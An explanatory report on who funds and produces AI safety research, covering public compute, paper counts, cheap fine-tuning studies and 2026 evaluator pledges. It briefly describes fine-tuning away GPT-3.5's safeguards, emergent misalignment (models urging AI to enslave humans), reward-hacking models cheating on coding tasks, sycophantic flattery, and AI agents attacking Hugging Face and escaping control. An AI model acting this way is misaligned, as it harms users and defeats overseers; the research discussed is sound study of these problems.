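The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on public supercomputers, along with computing and other resources that companies donate. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) lists federally funded systems with 1,360 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, introduced in 2022, as well as older chips.

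By mid-2025 the pilot had served more than 400 teams, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). If 400 teams had shared those 1,360 chips equally, each would have had between three and four. The actual division was uneven, and the machines also had other users. The cloud company Voltage Park promised the pilot one million hours of H100 time, which equals only about 114 chips running for a year.

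Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power developers had at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Holder | H100s or equivalent |
|---|---|
| NAIRR's federally funded systems, September 2025 | 1,360, plus older chips |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |

Developers use much of this compute to serve customers, so a fairer comparison would count only their safety research. If we apply the rough shares used earlier, with research taking 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute and safety taking 6 per cent of that, a million H100s would include 36,000 for safety. That is 26 times the number of H100-generation chips in the NAIRR systems, which serve every field of AI and much other science. Company researchers also have to compete for chips. Even at Nvidia, which designs them,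 the head of one research group told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was not having enough.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR (Bruch, 2026). Under NSF's terms, the centre cannot spend the money on buying or operating the hardware that researchers use for their projects. The award may therefore make public machines easier to use, but other programmes will have to pay for more of them. Public machines also mainly serve America's most research-intensive universities rather than its poorest ones. Allen and Taufer report that the research-intensive group accounted for about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023.

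### Who writes the safety papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from six American universities with research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They defined safety and reliability research broadly, as technical or policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models safer or more reliable, before or after release. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities published 795 such papers and the companies 383, a university share of 67 per cent. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions reduces the counts to 438 and 255, and the universities' share to 63 per cent.

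This sample leaves out most of the world's universities, so the academic share of the whole field could be higher. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University covers many more institutions. In its data, eight of the ten largest producers of safety articles from 2019 to 2024 were universities or public research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646. ETO counts as safety research any work on making AI systems do what they should "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. That includes bias and explainability, so many of the articles have little to do with catastrophic risk.

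Universities publish more, but in Strauss and colleagues' data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Safety also made up a larger share of the companies' published research on generative AI, about 17 per cent against 12 per cent for the universities when credit for each paper is split among its authors' institutions. By that measure, the universities do not contribute more than their share. However, the companies keep secret how they improve their models, which inflates their percentage.

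Joint papers complicate every such comparison because the university's credit depends on the counting rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the source of one rule in the table, marks a reference as industry-affiliated if an AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. Under that rule, a paper by three researchers at an AI company and two academics counts as industry-affiliated, even if the senior author is one of the academics.

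| Rule | Who applies it | Credit to the university |
|---|---|---|
| Any author counts | ETO | 1 paper |
| Each institution gets its share of the authors | Strauss and colleagues | 0.4 of a paper |
| The senior author decides | Hao and colleagues | 1 paper |
| The majority of authors decides | Bengio and colleagues | None |

None of these rules shows who made the research possible. A company may supply one author and the unreleased model that the study depends on. A student may do the work during a paid internship at a company but list only a university. The share of papers with university authors is therefore an upper limit on the share that universities produce without company help.

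### Why some research needs few chips

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. Four H100 GPUs, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take 14 years.

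Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. The same four chips would need about five minutes to train on 10 million tokens. A real project takes much longer because researchers repeat the training with different settings and test the results, but it can still fit within an academic budget.

Memory can also be a problem. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes for each parameter, or 128 gigabytes for this model, but one H100 holds only 80. Many researchers therefore leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. The unchanged parameters need only about 16 gigabytes, which leaves room on a single chip for the rest of the work.

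This is possible because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most often. Only 13 per cent of the papers focused on pre-training, the expensive initial stage and the only one at which projects used significantly more GPUs. Other safety research involves no training.

| Method | Main cost | Main weakness |
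|---|---|---|
| Theory | Researchers' time | Its assumptions may not fit real models |
| Experiments on small models | A few GPUs | Larger models may behave differently |
| Fine-tuning open-weight models | A few GPUs | The most capable models may be closed |
| Studies of human subjects | Payments to participants | A short study can miss lasting effects |
| Tests through paid access | A fee for each use | The developer can change or withdraw the model |

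Paid access to models can be very cheap. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi of Princeton and colleagues, most of them academics, weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. OpenAI charged them less than $0.20. *After the Award* (2026) lists programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that give outside researchers access. Free credits hide part of the cost of university research, as they do for METR.

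### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The model then sometimes misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, such as by giving dangerous advice or arguing that AI should enslave humans. About 20 per cent of its answers to selected questions were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to them.

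A control experiment indicated that the result depended more on the apparent intention behind the code than on its flaws. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same kind of code but did not misbehave elsewhere.

If each example averaged 400 tokens, one round of this training would have cost about $60 at OpenAI's price of $25 per million tokens. The whole study cost more because it involved repeated training, several models and many test questions. Even so, the computing was cheap compared with eight authors' time.

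One of those eight authors was independent, and the others came from universities in London, Warsaw, Toronto and Berkeley, two nonprofits and Britain's AISI. The senior author, Owain Evans, worked at both the nonprofit Truthful AI and the University of California, Berkeley, so universities supplied three or four of the authors, depending on how he is counted. The universities deserve part of the credit, but a nonprofit led the work and OpenAI had paid to train the main model.

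Developers soon used the finding. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had found patterns inside a model that controlled this kind of misbehaviour, and that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could correct it. In November Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Betley and colleagues had prevented misalignment in a similar way in their control, where the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

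Academics could also extend the research without more computing power. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in a model with only half a billion parameters, which one ordinary GPU can handle. This paper was another joint effort, with authors from academia and Google DeepMind.

### Flattery and its effects on people

Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with no company co-authors, tested 11 AI models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

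The researchers then ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. Paying the participants $5 each would have cost about $8,000.

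It is harder to show that this study changed what developers do. OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, months before the study appeared. But if users prefer flattery, a company has a commercial reason to leave some of it in, and less reason to publish evidence of the harm. Universities can publish such evidence, though they have not done so on a large scale. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems that arise in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice.

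### What remains out of reach

Academics cannot retrain a frontier model with one part of its training changed to see whether that part caused a behaviour. They can try this on small models, but some abilities and faults may appear only in large ones. According to Allen and Taufer, companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

More chips would solve only part of the problem. Strauss and colleagues point out that only developers have the records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and methods, and results of internal tests. More computing power would not tell a university how OpenAI trained its latest model or how often that model misled customers. For some questions, a modest project with access to these records would be more useful than an expensive one without it.

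### Sacrifice or ordinary work

A professor who moves from image recognition to AI safety earns the same salary and teaches the same courses, so the university loses some image research but spends no more money. Taxpayers cover much of the cost. In Hao and colleagues' study, only about 15 per cent of the papers named their funders. Of those, about 85 per cent had government money, 29 per cent had corporate money and 10 per cent had foundation money. Most of the papers were not about safety research, which probably depends more than other AI research on private donors and on special grants such as those of Britain's Alignment Project.

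Publishing safety research also helps academics win promotion, and students who produce a well-known result may later get well-paid jobs at AI companies. Unlike companies, academics usually have to publish a finding to be rewarded for it, so universities reliably produce open research even when the researchers care mainly about their careers.

The same rewards can distort what they study. Allen and Taufer warn that academics who need grants for promotion may reasonably study what funders will support instead of what they consider most important. The pressure is growing, since NSF's success rate for grant applications fell from 26 to 19 per cent in fiscal 2025. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 at the conferences it covers. That growth may reflect money and fashion as well as real concern about AI.

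*Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier research in which papers involving companies received significantly more citations than purely academic ones. Academics who want to be cited therefore have a reason to work with a developer, and perhaps to avoid offending it. Professors with permanent posts have some protection because they can criticise a company without losing their salary, but doctoral students who hope to work for that company are less free to do so.

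On this evidence, universities as institutions mostly do what the public pays them to do. Individual researchers are the strongest candidates for contributing more than their share. Someone who earns $150,000 at a university and turns down $500,000 from a developer gives up $350,000 a year, more than ten times the cost of renting four GPUs for a typical project. The researcher also enjoys the independence, which makes up for part of the lost pay. A student on a low stipend makes a smaller sacrifice than it seems if the training leads to a job at a developer a few years later.

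## How larger actors respond: spending less, copying or relying on others

When a small actor does more for AI safety, total effort may rise by more than it adds, by less, or not at all, depending on how larger actors respond. They may cut their own effort, as in the model where a large actor offset a small one's entire contribution. They may also copy the small actor, or use its work instead of doing the same work themselves.

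| Response | Effect on the total | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting back | Rises by less than the small actor adds | The large actor shrinks similar work soon afterwards and has no other reason to |
| Copying | Rises by more than the small actor adds | The large actor adopts the same practice when no law or accident explains it |
| Relying | Depends on how the large actor uses the money it saves | The large actor uses the small one's results and does little such work itself |

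Cutting back is the hardest response to observe, because no frontier developer appears to publish a yearly safety budget. OpenAI dissolved its team on controlling highly intelligent AI in 2024, while Anthropic was expanding, but nothing suggests that it did so because Anthropic was already handling the problem. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, then joined Anthropic. When a small company hires safety researchers from other companies, part of the safety effort it gains is lost elsewhere.

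### Why a costly first move can persuade

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked why rational people would voluntarily follow a leader who has a reason to mislead them. *Leading the Ignorant*, a later paper on free-riding, summarises his answer. Only the leader of a team knows how much a project will return, and the leader gains whenever the others work harder. The leader would like them to think the return is high even when it is low, so they have little reason to believe what the leader tells them. They have more reason to if they see the leader working hard too.

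In a hypothetical example, two companies can each adopt a safety measure at a cost of 4. Each adoption benefits each company by 6 if the danger is serious, but by only 1 if it is minor. The first company knows which is true, while its rival thinks the two are equally likely. The rival therefore expects a benefit of 3.5 from adopting the measure, which is less than the cost, so it does nothing. A warning from the first company won't change the rival's mind, because the first company gains from the rival's adoption in either case and so has reason to warn it even if the danger is minor.

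If the first company adopts the measure itself, the rival can conclude that the danger is serious, because with a minor danger the first company would give up 4 and gain only 2, even if the rival followed. The rival can then adopt the measure for its own benefit.

Private returns weaken this signal. If adopting the measure also gave the first company a reputational benefit of 3, it would gain 1 overall even when the danger was minor, and the rival could no longer infer anything from its choice. The benefits that help explain why Anthropic spends on safety may therefore make the spending less persuasive. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has repeated his charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's latest proposals. Anyone who agrees with him will see Anthropic's sacrifices as an investment and learn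 little from them about the danger.

### Leaders in the laboratory

Economists use public-goods games to study leading by example. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token a player puts into a common fund pays all four players 0.4 tokens each. Giving a token costs the giver 0.6 tokens but earns the group 1.6, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing. In the version with a leader, one player gives first and the other three see the amount before they choose.

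*Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled experiments that compared groups with and without a leader. Contributions were higher and more coordinated in groups with a leader, and the difference lasted over repeated rounds. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023) also found that leaders raised total contributions significantly, but followers gave on average about 79 per cent as much as the leader.

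In the four-player example, if the leader gave 10 tokens, each follower would give 7.9. The leader would finish with 23.5 tokens and each follower with 25.6. All of them would gain compared with the 20 tokens they would have kept if nobody gave, but the leader would gain the least. Eichenseer found that only a small proportion of players were willing to lead.

Whether leading pays depends on how many others follow. The leader breaks even on an extra token if three followers each respond with half a token, but loses money with only one follower, even if that follower matches the token in full. The 79 per cent figure is also weak evidence of how much followers respond to an extra token, because some would have given without a leader.

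Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested a different game, in which each extra unit of the good benefits a player less than the one before. This gives the first player a reason to hold back and let the second contribute. In one version, total contributions were indeed lower when the players moved in turn than when they moved at the same time. But first movers gained less than the theory predicted. A working paper on the experiment, with the same title, attributes this to second movers who punished low first contributions by giving less than was in their own interest.

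These results suggest that how larger actors respond to a smaller one depends on what it contributes. Rivals can save money by using a published method for detecting deception, but when a developer secures its models or opens its records, rivals can only copy the practice. Neither kind of game includes market competition, in which a developer that copies an expensive safety measure may lose customers to one that does not.

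### Safety policies after 2023

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls the first of its kind, is the best example of a small developer acting before larger ones. OpenAI and Google published similar policies within months, before the Seoul summit set any deadline for doing so.

The timing fits either imitation or a shared concern. All three companies employed researchers who worried about the same dangers, and governments had begun to ask developers about catastrophic risk. Policy details that a company working alone would be unlikely to choose, or internal records of why it wrote its policy, could help distinguish the two explanations. The case for imitation is weaker for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published as the Seoul deadline arrived. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, because the Seoul commitments were for a kind of policy that already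 existed in a working form.

Counting policies overstates how much the total contribution to AI safety rose, because the policy format spread much more widely than the demanding promise to stop if safeguards were not ready.

### The pledge on outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies.

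Altman agreed within hours and promised the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse a specific policy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the evaluators and warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

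Two weeks later Meta signed the White House accord along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Large companies were thus much more willing to promise outside checks than a slower pace.

OpenAI had its own reasons to be interested in slowing down. Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI had paused some training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei cited the same attack as one of his two reasons for writing. The attack helps explain why both companies wanted to act, but Anthropic's pledge better explains why OpenAI chose this measure on that day.

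OpenAI did not sign agreements with evaluators until 16 November, when it announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. By then it was under more pressure. California sued it that week over what the state called 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

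Anthropic had given METR access the month before, on terms that Reuters described in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The table compares those terms with OpenAI's, as reported by Mowshowitz and by NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
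| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, data and records for each assessment |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and restricted contact with employees |
| Length | Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Terms vary; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

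None of OpenAI's pilots checks whether the company keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task Amodei proposed for evaluators. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The narrower pilots still have some value. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards.

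The table shows Anthropic at its most open, but SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. Mowshowitz concludes that neither company has delivered everything it promised.

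By September, Anthropic was about as large as OpenAI, so in his reply Altman was copying a peer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A leading company has a commercial reason to favor a general slowdown, because it would make it harder for others to catch up.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A few hours later OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits would bind the whole industry if others agreed, but they are only a proposal, and OpenAI did not match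 Anthropic's delay. If rivals keep training during the delay, it will make Anthropic's next model safer but will not slow the field much.

Rivals also copy what makes AI more dangerous. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example pushes its competitors to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety practices. If he is right, Anthropic's net effect on safety is smaller than the improvement in its competitors' practices suggests, because some of that improvement only offsets the danger from faster progress.

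### Governments that followed Britain

AISI gave other governments a working example of a public body whose technical staff test new models with the developers' consent. But the United States announced its own institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit, so it was more likely responding to the same rapid progress in AI than copying AISI.

Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, two years after Britain. Australia has no frontier developer, and by then it could see what Britain's institute, AISI, had produced. The break-in at an Australian healthcare database did not prompt the decision, because it happened the following June. Australia had also backed cooperation between safety institutes at the Seoul summit, so it was acting on an international commitment as well. Both explanations give Britain some credit, because it created AISI, began the summits and co-hosted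 the one in Seoul.

The American government has also considered vetting new models before their release, which would resemble AISI's testing. Some of the arrangements for this already exist, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with both bodies. But American officials had reasons unrelated to Britain for considering vetting, including a series of break-ins by American companies' models. The September accord left the checks to companies and evaluators, and NPR reports that it signalled no government regulation for now.

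If the United States is copying Britain, it has copied the type of institution but not the level of funding, since CAISI receives a far smaller share of GDP. Proposals in Congress to raise CAISI's budget are some evidence that Britain's spending is not the reason America spends so little. A government content to leave the work to AISI would have little reason to discuss a tenfold increase.

### Using other people's tests

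Developers openly use the work of smaller organisations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the British and American institutes, METR and Apollo Research among the outside groups that help it check for major risks. It includes some of their findings in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI says these independent assessments supplement its internal work.

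A developer cannot produce an independent check on itself, however much it spends, so using METR's work can be sensible specialisation. Because METR refuses money from AI companies, OpenAI could not pay for this work in the usual way, and donors cover the cost instead. The cost would be trivial for OpenAI, which now takes in roughly as much every hour as METR spent in all of 2024.

Anthropic has tried paying an evaluator directly. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluations led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Developers could pay into such a pool according to their size and let someone else choose the evaluators. They would then share the cost without being able to pay for a favorable report.

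The American government relies on the same few groups. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that they gained importance because there was no federal push for regulation, while questions about their funding and access remained open. Relying on them is cheap but risky. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether a test result holds outside the test setting. When governments and developers all depend on a few tests, one mistaken result can mislead all of them.

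Whether a large actor is specialising or free-riding depends on what it does with the money it saves. Suppose a developer spends $3 million on safety tests, then stops making its own because a nonprofit produces equally good ones for $1 million. If the developer spends the $3 million on protecting its models from theft, the public has the same tests and better security. If it spends the money on training a more capable model, the public is no safer, and the nonprofit's donors have in effect saved the developer $3 million.

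Outsiders could distinguish these cases if developers published their safety spending by type of work for several years. A developer's treatment of its evaluators is also evidence, because a developer that values their work has a reason to give them good access, act on their findings and help replace them if they close. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. If they are right, OpenAI was making it harder for evaluators to do the work it cites, but outsiders cannot verify either account.

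The same test applies to governments. Singapore is specialising when it uses other countries' research and spends its own money on testing models in Asian languages. A government that cites AISI's findings but funds no testing, research or staff of its own is leaving British taxpayers to pay for the work.
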